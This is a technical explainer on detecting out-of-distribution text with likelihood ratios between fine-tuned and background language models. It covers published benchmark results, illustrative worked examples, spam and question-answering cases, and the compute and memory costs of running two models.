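Results on seven-word requests may not hold for longer texts. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He compared likelihood with maximum softmax probability on 14 pairs of datasets, many with longer texts. For likelihood, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters, on the in-distribution text and used its per-token likelihood. The softmax score came from a RoBERTa classifier of similar size. They did not test a background model.

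Likelihood did better than the softmax score on 11 of the 12 pairs with a background shift, with an average AUROC of 0.879 compared with 0.674. These pairs were reviews from different sources, or datasets for natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The exception was the pair with MNLI as in-distribution data and RTE as OOD data, where likelihood got 0.680 and the softmax score 0.765. MNLI covers ten genres, including fiction and telephone calls, so a model trained on it may assign higher likelihood to other styles. When Arora and colleagues instead trained on one MNLI genre and tested on another, likelihood did better in all 20 comparisons.

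The softmax score did best on both pairs with a semantic shift. On unseen categories of Wikipedia articles, it scored 0.888 and likelihood scored 0.754, a smaller gap than on the news categories. However, likelihood raised fewer false alarms than the softmax score on the Wikipedia articles when the threshold was set to catch 95% of the OOD articles.

Arora and colleagues also tested whole film reviews from IMDB as in-distribution data and single film-review sentences from SST-2 as OOD data. The total log-likelihood had an AUROC near 0, but dividing it by the number of tokens raised the AUROC to 0.969. This supports the explanation that length caused the similar failure with newsgroup posts.

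This pattern matters for the ratio, which is meant to remove the background features that help likelihood detect a background shift. For example, the word "restaurant" may appear in a business review but is rare in film reviews. A foreground model trained on film reviews gives it a low probability, but so does a background model trained on altered film reviews, so much of the evidence cancels. The ratio should therefore help most when the shift is semantic. The assistant results fit this prediction, with a large gain on SNIPS and small or negative changes on ROSTD for the unlabelled model, but two datasets are not enough to confirm it.

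### Why does repeated text look familiar?

Likelihood failed badly on some of the deliberately difficult test sets that Arora and colleagues took from earlier research. The in-distribution data was MNLI, whose examples are pairs of sentences. Likelihood's AUROC was 0.196 on a test set that added "and true is true" five times to the first sentence, 0.045 on one where the second sentence repeated most of the first but replaced a word with its opposite, and 0.275 on one with repeated wording about numbers. The softmax score was close to guessing on the first two, at 0.516 and 0.553, and reached 0.758 on the third.

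Arora and colleagues attribute these failures to repetition, which raises the probability of each word. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2020) found that the probability of a phrase rises each time it is repeated, for the vast majority of phrases tested, even random ones. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect with a 750-million-parameter transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. When a sentence appeared a second time, more than 90% of its tokens had a higher probability than they did the first time, even if the sentence was made of random tokens. The probabilities rose further with more copies, then levelled off.

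Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a shortcut, which is to find an earlier place where the same words occurred and copy the word that came next. In an invented example of the effect on a per-token score, a 20-token sentence with an average log-probability of −3.5 is followed by five copies of "and true is true". Each word in the first copy has a log-probability of −3, and each word in the other four has −0.3.

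| Text | Tokens | Total log-likelihood | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 20 | −70.0 | −3.50 |
| With the phrase added once | 24 | −82.0 | −3.42 |
| With the phrase added five times | 40 | −86.8 | −2.17 |

The total still falls, but the average rises, so a per-token detector scores the repetitive text as more familiar. Arora and colleagues point out that someone could use this to get an off-topic input past the detector.

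Likelihood can still detect OOD inputs that contain a lot of repetition. It reached 0.983 on HANS, another test set, even though the sentences in each HANS pair share most of their words. The sentences follow fixed templates, and their unusual wording may outweigh the effect of repetition.

### Would a background model cancel the repetition?

A background model would cancel the effect if it copied as well as the foreground model. Both models would then give each repeated word a log-likelihood of about −0.3, so the 16 words in the last four copies would add nothing to the log-likelihood ratio. If the background model could not copy and gave each of these words −2.3, they would add 32 to the log-likelihood ratio. The repetitive text would look even more familiar, whether or not the detector divided by length.

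Training on altered text could produce such a background model. In transformers, researchers attribute copying largely to induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that these heads need repeated word pairs in the training text. It defines reliability as how often a repeated word is followed by the same word as before. At a replacement rate of 50%, the words after both occurrences remain unchanged only a quarter of the time, so reliability falls to about a quarter of its original value, ignoring accidental matches. At 10%, it falls only to about 81% of the original value.

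Other work links copying to repetition in the training data. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found that models generate much less repetitive text if training often hides repeated words from the attention mechanism. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) cites a finding by Aoyama and Wilcox that the frequency of repeated word pairs governs whether induction heads form. It also describes an unresolved disagreement about whether repetitive output comes mainly from the data or from the trained network.

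Heavy word replacement may therefore make the repetition problem worse, but none of these studies tested a likelihood ratio on repeated text. The argument applies mainly to transformers, since the LSTMs Gangal and colleagues used have no attention heads. A background model that learned from ordinary text is more likely to cancel the effect. For example, the pretrained model Zhang and colleagues use as a background should copy about as well as its fine-tuned version.

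## What changes when a large pretrained model is the background?

Fine-tuning a pretrained language model gives a developer both models the ratio needs. The fine-tuned model is the foreground and the original is the background, so the developer doesn't have to choose a noise scheme or train a second model. In most tests, these pairs detect unfamiliar text better than the LSTM pairs did, but they do worse than plain likelihood on some spam and can rank short questions almost exactly backwards.

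With such a pair, the log-likelihood ratio measures how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the probability of a text. Here are two requests to the voice assistant, with invented log-likelihoods.

| Request | Foreground | Noise-trained background | Pretrained background | Ratio, noise-trained | Ratio, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| set an alarm | −4.5 | −13.2 | −9.0 | 8.7 | 4.5 |
| fix a pot of coffee | −24.0 | −27.0 | −17.0 | 3.0 | −7.0 |

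The noise-trained model was trained only on altered requests about alarms, reminders and the weather, so it predicts the coffee request about as badly as the foreground model does. The pretrained model was trained on plenty of text about coffee, so it gives the request a higher probability than the foreground model does, which makes the ratio negative. The pretrained model also predicts "set an alarm" fairly well, so the ratio for that request shrinks, but the gap between the two requests' ratios grows from 5.7 to 11.5.

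Zhang and colleagues assume that unfamiliar inputs are ordinary language, most of which a pretrained model covers. The two models in the likelihood ratio have the same architecture and split text into the same tokens, which avoids the kind of mismatch that spoiled Schirrmeister and colleagues' pairing of Glow with PixelCNN.

### GPT-2 against a smaller encoder

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without In-Domain Labels*, tested the idea with GPT-2 Medium, a pretrained model with about 355 million parameters. Besides ROSTD and SNIPS, they used Stack Overflow question titles and web search snippets, holding out some topics in each as OOD. For comparison, they trained pairs of LSTMs using the square-root scheme of Gangal and colleagues. The table gives the AUROC.

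| Score | ROSTD | SNIPS | Stack Overflow | Search snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token likelihood, LSTM | 0.988 | 0.924 | 0.724 | 0.818 |
| Ratio, LSTM and noise-trained LSTM | 0.968 | 0.934 | 0.700 | 0.821 |
| Per-token likelihood, GPT-2 | 0.989 | 0.937 | 0.778 | 0.824 |
| Ratio, fine-tuned and pretrained GPT-2 | 0.992 | 0.953 | 0.798 | 0.803 |
| The same ratio, per token | 0.993 | 0.944 | 0.785 | 0.827 |
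| Clustering and contrastive learning | 0.997 | 0.976 | 0.837 | 0.947 |
| Mahalanobis distance, RoBERTa trained with labels | 0.998 | 0.983 | 0.920 | 0.973 |

The GPT-2 ratio beats the LSTM ratio on three of the four datasets, and on all four when it is computed per token. Jin and colleagues conclude that an unmodified pretrained model makes a better background than one trained on noised text. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the background, because the foreground also changed from an LSTM to GPT-2, and they never trained a GPT-2 background on noised text.

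The ratio looks weaker against a single GPT-2 whose likelihood is divided by length. Adding the background model improved results by 0.003 on ROSTD, 0.016 on SNIPS and 0.020 on Stack Overflow, but worsened them by 0.021 on search snippets. On the last three datasets, results varied about as much between random splits. Jin and colleagues themselves say the single-model score is comparable and needs less compute.

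Noise-trained backgrounds may help because they reduce the effect of sentence length on the score. Across the four datasets, the likelihood under the noise-trained LSTM had a correlation of between −0.785 and −0.950 with sentence length. Subtracting it brought the score's correlation with length close to zero on ROSTD (0.014), but only to −0.570 on Stack Overflow. If the background helps mainly by removing the effect of length, dividing by length works better and needs no second model. The resulting per-token score's correlations with length all lay between −0.1 and 0.05. This fits the results on ROSTD, where the per-token LSTM score clearly beat the LSTM ratio. On SNIPS the ratio did better, so the noise-trained background probably removes something else there as well.

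The best of the methods without labels scores sentences using an encoder instead of a language model's likelihood. Jin and colleagues trained DistilBERT, an encoder with about 66 million parameters that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, with two objectives. One groups the sentences into clusters. The other, contrastive learning, encodes each sentence twice with different units switched off at random, then pulls the two results together and pushes those of other sentences away. They then fitted a simple density model to the encoded training sentences and used it to score new ones. On search snippets, this method reached 0.947, while the best likelihood-based score reached 0.827.

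Jin and colleagues think the clusters are the reason, since a language model treats the in-distribution text as one undivided mass, while an encoder that has found its groups can draw a tighter boundary. The comparison is a little generous to their method, because they chose the number of clusters by how well it detected OOD examples in a validation set. For search snippets the best number was 30, although the data had only six in-distribution topics. (On ROSTD all this training was unnecessary, since a pretrained encoder with no further training got 0.998.)

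### Larger language models

Zhang and colleagues object that GPT-2 has too few parameters and too little training data to test the ratio fairly by today's standards. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, and Mistral 7B. They made the foreground model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them, and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out text.

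That last step matters because a foreground model that memorised its training texts would give new in-distribution texts a low probability. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) reports that a Llama model is less prone to this kind of overfitting when it is fine-tuned to predict text, as the ratio requires, than when it is fine-tuned as a classifier.

With 20 Newsgroups as in-distribution data, the ratio from either Llama-2 model had an AUROC of 1.000 on six far-OOD datasets, including the film sentences and image captions on which plain likelihood had failed. Mistral's ratio scored between 0.995 and 0.999. The ratio therefore avoids the length effect, but the test was already nearly solved. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) had reported scores between 0.990 and 1.000 on the same six datasets by measuring distances in a pretrained RoBERTa without fine-tuning.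 Four older methods in the same comparison scored at least 0.919 on every dataset.

Near OOD separates the methods better. Zhang and colleagues reran three earlier detectors on the same splits as their own.

| Score | ROSTD, AUROC | SNIPS, AUROC | CLINC150, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood, Llama-2 7B | 0.960 | 0.912 | 0.821 |
| Ratio, Llama-2 7B | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.917 |
| Ratio, Llama-2 13B | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.915 |
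| Ratio, Mistral 7B | 0.992 | 0.987 | 0.913 |
| Gangal and colleagues, rerun | 0.981 | 0.955 | 0.883 |
| Jin and colleagues, rerun | 0.990 | 0.963 | 0.902 |
| Podolskiy and colleagues, rerun (Mahalanobis distance, uses labels) | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.982 |

The likelihood ratio with any of the three models outperformed every other method that doesn't use the labels. The largest practical gain was on SNIPS, where FPR95 fell from 39.1% with plain likelihood to 2.9% with the Llama-2 7B ratio. Increasing the model size from 7 to 13 billion parameters made almost no difference.

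The gain over plain likelihood probably overstates the background model's contribution. Zhang and colleagues used the total log-likelihood as their baseline, which scored 0.960 on ROSTD. Jin and colleagues got 0.989 from a much smaller GPT-2 with a per-token score. Some of the likelihood ratio's improvement from 0.960 to 0.994 may therefore come from removing the effect of text length. The baseline was weaker still if it came from the model before fine-tuning, as Zhang and colleagues' notation suggests.

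The lead over Jin and colleagues' method isn't settled either. Their method scored 0.990 on ROSTD when rerun, but Jin and colleagues had reported 0.997, which is higher than the score of any ratio in the table. The SNIPS result comes from a single split, with requests about the weather and restaurant bookings held out, whereas Jin and colleagues averaged over five random splits.

### Why labels help so much on CLINC150

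The detector that uses labels is far ahead only on CLINC150, at 0.982 against 0.917. The difference in FPR95 is larger, 9.2% against 38.4%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes. CLINC150 has 150 in-distribution intents, while their SNIPS split has five and ROSTD has about a dozen, so CLINC150's labels give a detector more information. This explanation seems reasonable but is probably incomplete, because the results of Jin and colleagues show that a detector using labels can win by a wide margin with far fewer classes. In their tests, a Mahalanobis detector trained with labels beat the best likelihood-based score by 0.12 with 13 or 14 in-distribution topics on Stack Overflow, and by almost 0.15 with six topics on search snippets. The likelihood ratios in those tests came from GPT-2, and a larger model might have narrowed the gap.

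The ratio doesn't use labels, so the number of labels also can't explain why the ratio's score drops from 0.994 on ROSTD to 0.917 on CLINC150. One possibility, which nobody seems to have tested, is that requests with 150 different intents cover so much of daily life that fine-tuning on them leaves the foreground model close to a general one. Its advantage over the background model would then be almost as large on unfamiliar requests as on familiar ones.

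Model size doesn't seem to limit detection on this dataset. In Podolskiy and colleagues' experiments, the ratio between two small LSTMs did about as well as Llama-2's, and a RoBERTa classifier's maximum softmax probability did better. The splits may not match exactly, so small differences between these results aren't meaningful. Still, someone with labelled requests like these would struggle to justify using two copies of Llama-2.

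### Spam that is not ordinary language

Spam filtering looks like a natural use for the method, because a company can fine-tune a model on its legitimate messages and treat spam as OOD. Zhang and colleagues tried this on four collections. The last column shows results for a variant in which they also fine-tuned the background model, on spam.

| Collection | Plain likelihood, 7B | Ratio, 7B | Ratio, 13B | Ratio, 7B, background tuned on spam |
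|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS | 0.960 | 0.866 | 0.810 | 1.000 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.941 | 0.998 |
| Enron | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| LingSpam | 0.552 | 0.967 | 0.933 | 0.998 |

On SMS text messages, adding the background model makes detection much worse. FPR95 rises from 8.8% to 48.7%, and to 76.1% with the 13-billion-parameter pair. On SpamAssassin, AUROC hardly changes, but FPR95 triples from 9.6% to 29.6%. On Enron emails, however, the likelihood ratio beats plain likelihood by 0.27.

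Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the assumption that OOD inputs are ordinary language. SMS spammers often misspell words to get past filters, and the SpamAssassin messages contain a lot of machine-formatted material, such as email headers. A pretrained model has no particular advantage on either kind of text. These invented log-probabilities per token illustrate the effect on the score.

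| Message | Foreground | Background | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text message | −3.0 | −4.0 | 1.0 |
| Spam in standard English | −4.5 | −3.5 | −1.0 |
| Spam with disguised spellings | −7.0 | −8.0 | 1.0 |

Plain likelihood easily catches the disguised spam because its tokens are hard to predict. They are just as hard for the background model to predict, so the subtraction removes this evidence and the ratio misses the spam. In the example, the foreground model even assigns the disguised spam a slightly higher likelihood than the background model does. That could happen in practice if legitimate text messages contain many abbreviations and odd spellings, because fine-tuning on them would raise the probability of odd spellings in general.

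This explanation fits the pattern, but Zhang and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results and did not test it, for instance by correcting the spelling and rescoring the messages. They also don't explain why the larger pair does worse on three of the four collections, though the LoRA settings, which were the same throughout, may suit one size better than another. Without examples of spam, an operator cannot know which score to use. The ratio is the safer choice, since its worst result with the 7-billion-parameter pair is 0.866, compared with 0.552 for plain likelihood.

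Fine-tuning the background model on spam fixes the problem. The tuned model learns the disguised spellings and the formatting and gives them a higher probability than the foreground model does, so the ratio turns negative. In terms of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the background model now estimates the real OOD distribution. But this is ordinary supervised classification with two very large models. A support vector machine, a classic classifier that needs very little compute, scored between 0.990 and 1.000 on the same four collections when trained on the same kind of examples. Like any filter trained on known spam, the tuned pair may miss new kinds of spam.

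### Four scores for a question and its answer

A specialised question-answering model, say one fine-tuned on mathematics, should recognise questions outside its subject. Zhang and colleagues expected the ratio to struggle here because questions are short. They therefore let the fine-tuned model write an answer first, and compared four scores. With q for the question and a for the answer, and with the sign turned so that a low value means OOD, these are

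- question only: LLR(q) = log p_f(q) − log p_b(q)
- answer only: LLR(a) = log p_f(a) − log p_b(a), scoring the answer as if it stood alone
- question and answer together: LLR(q, a) = log p_f(q, a) − log p_b(q, a)
- answer given question: LLR(a | q) = LLR(q, a) − LLR(q)

The answers can show that a question is out of distribution. MetaMath, a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned on mathematics, calculated that 30 out of 50 states is 60% when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants. When asked who had offered someone his daughter, it kept repeating one sentence about the daughter.

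The unfamiliar questions came from SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and PIQA (everyday practical problems). The familiar questions covered school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), law and medicine. Each of these subjects had its own fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. This table gives the AUROC for six of the combinations.

| Familiar against OOD questions | Question only | Answer only | Both together | Answer given question |
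|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K against SQuAD | 0.112 | 0.546 | 0.536 | 0.688 |
| MATH against SQuAD | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.653 | 0.739 |
| MATH against PIQA | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| Legal against SQuAD | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.205 | 0.392 |
| Legal against PIQA | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.854 | 0.005 |
| Medical against SQuAD | 0.902 | 0.794 | 0.897 | 0.576 |

Zhang and colleagues say that questions are too short and uninformative for the ratio, but that would give an AUROC near 0.5, not 0.112. The question-only score does separate school mathematics from SQuAD, but in the wrong direction. Length may be one cause. If fine-tuning taught the model to write solutions but made it worse at predicting questions by 0.1 per token, a 60-token word problem would get a ratio of −6.0 and an eight-token trivia question −0.8, so the word problem would look less familiar. Dividing by length would help in that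 case, but Zhang and colleagues did not try it. Length alone doesn't explain why the same score works so well against PIQA.

The paper recommends the answer-only score, describing it as consistently better than the others and always above 0.5, but its full results contradict both claims. For MATH against SQuAD, scoring the answer given the question yields an AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.638 for answer-only. Answer-only has the highest AUROC in three of the 18 combinations tested, which include some with a 13-billion-parameter MetaMath, and all three involve legal questions. For medical questions, scoring the question alone works best against all three OOD sets. With the larger MetaMath, answer-only falls to 0.496 on GSM8K against SQuAD, no better than chance.

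The answer-only score at least never fails badly. Its lowest result is 0.496, while the lowest for the other three scores are 0.052, 0.205 and 0.005. This is a good reason to prefer it when no OOD questions are available to choose among the four, but it doesn't make the detector good, since its FPR95 for MATH against SQuAD is 89%.

The collapse of the answer-given-question score on legal questions has a plausible mathematical reason. Because the fine-tuned model samples the answer itself, the average score over possible answers is

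E[LLR(a | q)] = KL(p_f(· | q) ‖ p_b(· | q))

This quantity can't be negative. It measures how much fine-tuning has changed the answers to this question, but it doesn't directly measure whether the question is familiar. If fine-tuning changes the answers to mathematics questions most, those questions get the highest scores and the detector works. The legal model shows the opposite pattern, with a PIQA question outscoring a legal one in more than 99% of pairs. Perhaps its legal answers stay close to what the pretrained model would write, while its answers to practical problems shift towards a legal style. The score is also a sum over the answer's tokens, so longer answers tend to score higher whatever the subject.

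Zhang and colleagues suggest using the ratio to decide whether the specialised or the general model should answer. That would be risky because the score's direction changes from one subject to another. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) also uses the idea that the response contains evidence the prompt lacks, analysing prompts and responses together to catch harmful requests that look harmless on their own.

### Newer models, and texts a model has already seen

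No one appears to have published an independent test of this ratio on language models released in 2025 or 2026, and Llama-2 dates from 2023. Some support for the ratio comes from a related task, detecting AI-written text, where a detector that relies on one model's likelihood can wrongly flag human writing. In *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), subtracting the log-likelihood under a GPT-2 fine-tuned on a broad range of human text raised the AUROC from 0.838 to 0.992 on one set of human writing and from 0.805 to 0.907 on another. Those figures use the best-performing weighting of the background model, and the correction made the detector worse at recognising text from different AI models.

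Scores other than the likelihood ratio can also rank texts backward. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) tests a distance computed from a language model's internal features, treating a larger distance as a sign that text is OOD. This distance got an AUROC of 0.742 on spam but 0.444, below chance, on hate speech. Using labelled validation examples to choose whether larger or smaller distances meant OOD for each of four tasks raised the average AUROC only from 0.575 to 0.625.

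A pretrained background model may also have been trained on some of the test texts. This is possible for Llama-2 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, because their datasets were public before it came out, and they did not check whether this affected their results. Such overlap could matter because language models give higher probabilities to word sequences that occur more often in their training data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) confirms this for OLMo, whose training data is open to inspection, by finding a strong correlation between a statement's perplexity and how often its word sequences occur in that data.

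How a large pretrained background model affects the ratio depends on which texts it saw in pretraining. Suppose a new in-distribution request has an average log-likelihood of −3.5 per token under the background model and −1.5 under the foreground model, for a log-ratio of 2.0 per token. If pretraining had included that request, the averages might be −0.5 and −0.4. Fine-tuning can barely raise the likelihood further, so the log-ratio falls to 0.1 and the request looks out-of-distribution. This contamination would make the published results too low.

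Memorised OOD texts could have the opposite effect. If fine-tuning erases part of what the model memorised, the foreground model gives these texts a lower probability than the background model does, and the detector flags them more easily than new ones. The published detection scores would then be too high. Developers seldom release their training data, so the practical way to check is to repeat the experiments with requests and messages written after the pretrained model's training ended.

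## What do the extra language models cost?

Computing the ratio requires running two language models on every input. This can add a few per cent to a classifier's compute or multiply it more than a hundredfold, depending on the size of the models and which of them the operator already runs.

Three papers describe what the extra language models require, each relative to a different starting point. Ren and colleagues put the running time at twice that of a standard generative model, because a background model of the same architecture also has to score the input. That figure is right for someone who already runs a generative model. A laboratory that runs only a classifier would have to add both LSTMs, the generative model and the background model.

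Gangal and colleagues wanted a background model with few parameters that would run quickly on new requests, so they chose a single-layer LSTM and tried 64, 128 and 256 units. The foreground model also adds computation unless the assistant uses the generative classifier to choose the intent as well. If an ordinary classifier chooses the intent, the assistant has to run both language models in addition to that classifier.

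Zhang and colleagues point out that many practitioners probably already have both a pretrained model and a fine-tuned version of it, and so need no further training. But detection still requires running both models on every input. A company that serves only the fine-tuned model also has to load the original into memory, while one that already serves both, perhaps as a specialised and a general assistant, needs only the extra computation.

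### Training, tuning and upkeep

Training two models takes about twice as much compute as training one, but tuning can take far more. For the DNA test, Ren and colleagues compared 20 settings of the background model, each of which requires its own training run. If every run was as long as the foreground model's, the background model took 20 times as much training as the foreground model. Gangal and colleagues could choose from four replacement rates, three replacement schemes and three network sizes, which gives 36 possible background models, although each is small.

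If the background model is pretrained, only the foreground model needs fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues typically ran 10 to 20 passes over the data, adjusting the learning rate to the size of the dataset. For short requests, this takes little computation. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per token as scoring. The 30,521 training requests in ROSTD contain about 209,000 words, so 20 passes with a 7-billion-parameter model take about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, counting one token per word. The foreground LSTM for DNA has only about 16 million parameters, but it processed 22.5 billion bases during training, which took about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 12 times as many.

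After that, the amount of maintenance depends on what changes. Retraining the classifier on the same requests does not affect the ratio, because the ratio doesn't use the classifier. But when the assistant gains a new intent, the foreground model needs training on the new requests, or the detector will tend to flag them. A background model trained on altered requests needs retraining too, while a pretrained one can stay as it is. With either kind of background model, the operator has to choose a new threshold.

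A Mahalanobis detector scores text using the classifier's internal features. Every retraining changes those features, so the detector needs new averages and a new covariance matrix each time. Computing them takes one pass over some in-distribution data, which is much less work than fine-tuning a language model.

### Compute and memory for a short request

A model with N parameters performs about 2N operations per token, because it multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a sum. This count leaves out the comparisons between tokens in a transformer's attention layers, which add about 1% for a 7-billion-parameter model reading 400 tokens. A parameter takes two bytes in the common 16-bit format, so 7 billion parameters occupy 14 GB.

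Suppose an assistant uses a classifier with 110 million parameters. The table gives what various detectors would add to it, calculated from these rules.

| Detector | Added compute, as a multiple of the classifier's | Added weights |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0 | 0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.001 | 0.001 GB |
| Ratio, two LSTMs with 256 units | 0.06 | 0.02 GB |
| Ensemble of 5 classifiers | 4 | 0.9 GB |
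| Ratio, two GPT-2 Medium models | 6.5 | 1.4 GB |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 19 | 4.2 GB |
| Ratio, two 7-billion-parameter models | 127 | 28 GB |

(The Mahalanobis row assumes 150 classes, 768 features and a seven-token request. The LSTM row assumes a vocabulary of 11,500 words, about the size of ROSTD's, with each word represented by 100 numbers.)

The size of the language models affects compute much more than their number does. A pair of small LSTMs needs less compute than a single extra classifier, while a pair of 7-billion-parameter models needs more than six times as much as an ensemble of 20. High compute is therefore an objection to particular language models rather than to the likelihood ratio itself. An ensemble also requires training all 5 or 20 of its classifiers.

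Memory may be a bigger obstacle than compute. Zhang and colleagues ran their smaller models on graphics cards with 24 or 32 GB of memory. At 16 bits per parameter, two 7-billion-parameter models would not fit together on the 24 GB card and would leave little room on the 32 GB one. A researcher can avoid this problem by scoring the whole test set with one model, then unloading it and loading the next. An assistant that must answer each request as it arrives can't do that, so it needs a larger card or a second one.

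### When the deployed model is already a language model

The cost looks very different if the assistant already uses a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter language model, which reads the request and writes out the name of the intent. Reading the request gives the foreground likelihood at no extra cost. The detector adds only the background model's pass, which roughly doubles the compute, and another 14 GB of weights. (Adapters can reduce the memory.)

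This saving depends on how the company built its system. The serving software has to keep the probabilities the model assigns to the request's tokens, even though generating the answer requires only the prediction after the last token. The model also has to still predict the next token. Some developers turn a language model into a classifier by replacing the layer that makes this prediction with one that outputs labels, and the resulting model can no longer compute the request's likelihood.

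If fine-tuning taught the model to predict only the label that follows each request, it didn't directly raise the probability of the requests themselves. The difference between the two models may then be a poor measure of whether a request is familiar. The company would need to fine-tune another foreground model on the text of the requests, so the detector would again add two models.

### Scoring a question and its answer

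For question answering, the amount of extra computation depends on which of the four scores an operator uses. For example, a fine-tuned model processes 400 tokens to read a 100-token question and write a 300-token answer. The table shows how many tokens each score adds to that total.

| Score | Extra tokens, fine-tuned model | Extra tokens, pretrained model | Added compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0 | 100 | 25% |
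| Question and answer together | 0 | 400 | 100% |
| Answer given question | 0 | 400 | 100% |
| Answer only | 300 | 300 | 150% |

The answer-only score, which Zhang and colleagues recommend, takes the most computation because the fine-tuned model has to process its own answer a second time. When it generated the answer, it predicted each token from the question and the answer so far. The answer-only score needs each token's probability without the question, so those predictions can't be reused. The score also needs two complete models in memory when the fine-tuned model is MetaMath, because its developers changed all of Llama-2's weights instead of training an adapter.

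The order changes when answers are short. With 10-token answers instead of 300-token ones, the answer-only score adds only 18%, the question-only score adds 91%, and the other two still add 100%.

The question-only score is the only one available before the model starts writing. If the detector flags a question, the system can skip the answer and save 300 tokens. An accepted question then takes 500 tokens of processing and a rejected one takes 200. When a third of questions are rejected, the average is 400, the same as without a detector. If more are rejected, the detector saves compute. But this score also ranked trivia questions as more familiar to a mathematics model than mathematics questions were, so the saving would often come from rejecting questions the model should have answered.

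### Why the delay grows less than the compute

A transformer writes an answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the processor has to read all the model's weights from memory. When a model scores a text, the whole text already exists, so the model can process all positions together and the processor reads the weights only once.

Suppose a processor can, each second, read 1,000 GB of weights and perform 100 trillion operations. Reading the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 milliseconds per token, so writing 300 tokens takes about 4.2 seconds. Rescoring the answer with both models takes 8.4 trillion operations, or 84 milliseconds. The answer-only score therefore adds 150% to the compute but only about 2% to the delay.

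The difference is smaller on a busy server, which writes answers for many users at once. The server reads the weights once for all of them, so the number of operations becomes the limit. The extra compute then reduces how many users each processor can serve, even if no user notices a delay.

For a seven-token request to the assistant, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic. Each 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 milliseconds on the same processor, so running both takes about 28 milliseconds in sequence, or 14 on separate processors. A person speaking to the assistant would hardly notice either delay. The main expense here is the hardware that keeps 28 GB of weights loaded in memory.

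LSTMs don't have the same advantage in scoring, since each step needs the result of the previous one. A 250-base DNA read takes 250 steps in a row. This sequential processing matters little when a laboratory has many reads to score, because the processor can score thousands of them at the same time.

### One pass for all the labels

The generative classifier that Gangal and colleagues use calculates the probability of the request under each label, but only its output layer has to run again for each one. The shared LSTM doesn't, because the label is added after it has read the words so far.

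Sharing the LSTM across labels saves little computation when the vocabulary is large, because the output layer still has to run once for each label. For a network with 300 units and a vocabulary of 11,500 words, about the size they used, the LSTM needs roughly 0.75 million multiplications per word and the output layer 3.7 million. With twelve labels, sharing the LSTM reduces the total from about 53 million multiplications per word to 45 million.

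A program can save much more computation by splitting the output layer. Before the softmax, the layer adds a part that depends on the LSTM's state to a part that depends on the label. The program can calculate the first part once per word, and the second once per label before any request arrives. Each label then requires only 11,500 additions and a softmax at every word, so 150 intents would take less than 150 times the work.

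### Measured time and memory

Measurements from a related task, detecting AI-written text, support the estimate that two models need twice the computing resources of one. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors that used 7-billion-parameter Falcon models at 16 bits per parameter and read at most 1,024 tokens of each text. The table gives the averages for 200 texts on one RTX A6000 graphics card.

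| Detector | Time per text | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scores from one model | 0.113–0.122 s | 14.21 GB |
| One model, two contexts | 0.176 s | 15.80 GB |
| Fast-DetectGPT, two models | 0.233 s | 28.19 GB |

Fast-DetectGPT runs two full models over the same text, although it does not compute a likelihood ratio. It took 1.9 to 2.1 times as long as the simple scores and used 1.98 times the memory. The memory figures are close to the 14 and 28 GB that the two-byte rule gives for the weights. At these speeds, a million texts a day would fully occupy 2.7 such cards with two models, or 1.3 to 1.4 with one.

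Tang and colleagues propose the detector in the middle row. It scores each token twice with the same model, once with all the earlier text as context and once with only the preceding token. This takes about one and a half times as long as a simple score but needs only 11% more memory, because there is no second set of weights.

These times are for texts much longer than seven-word requests. The ratios between the rows are more useful than the times themselves, but the ratios could also change on other hardware or when a server processes many texts together.

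### Both models have to score the same text

A pretrained model and its fine-tuned version normally use the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. If an operator saves money by pairing the foreground model with a smaller model from another family, the two may split the text differently. Their total log-likelihoods are still roughly comparable, but their per-token averages are not. Each total only approximates the log-probability of the text, because a text can usually be split in several ways and each model scores only one of them.

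Suppose both models give a request a log-likelihood of −30, but one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 15. The per-token averages are −3 and −2, which differ by 1 even though the log-likelihoods are equal. Dividing both totals by the number of characters avoids this.

A more serious mismatch, which changing the units doesn't fix, occurs when one model replaces every word outside its vocabulary with a single "unknown" token. That token's probability covers all unknown words together. If it is 0.01 and the other model gives "espresso" a probability of 0.0001, the first model appears to predict the word a hundred times better, although it cannot distinguish "espresso" from any other unknown word.

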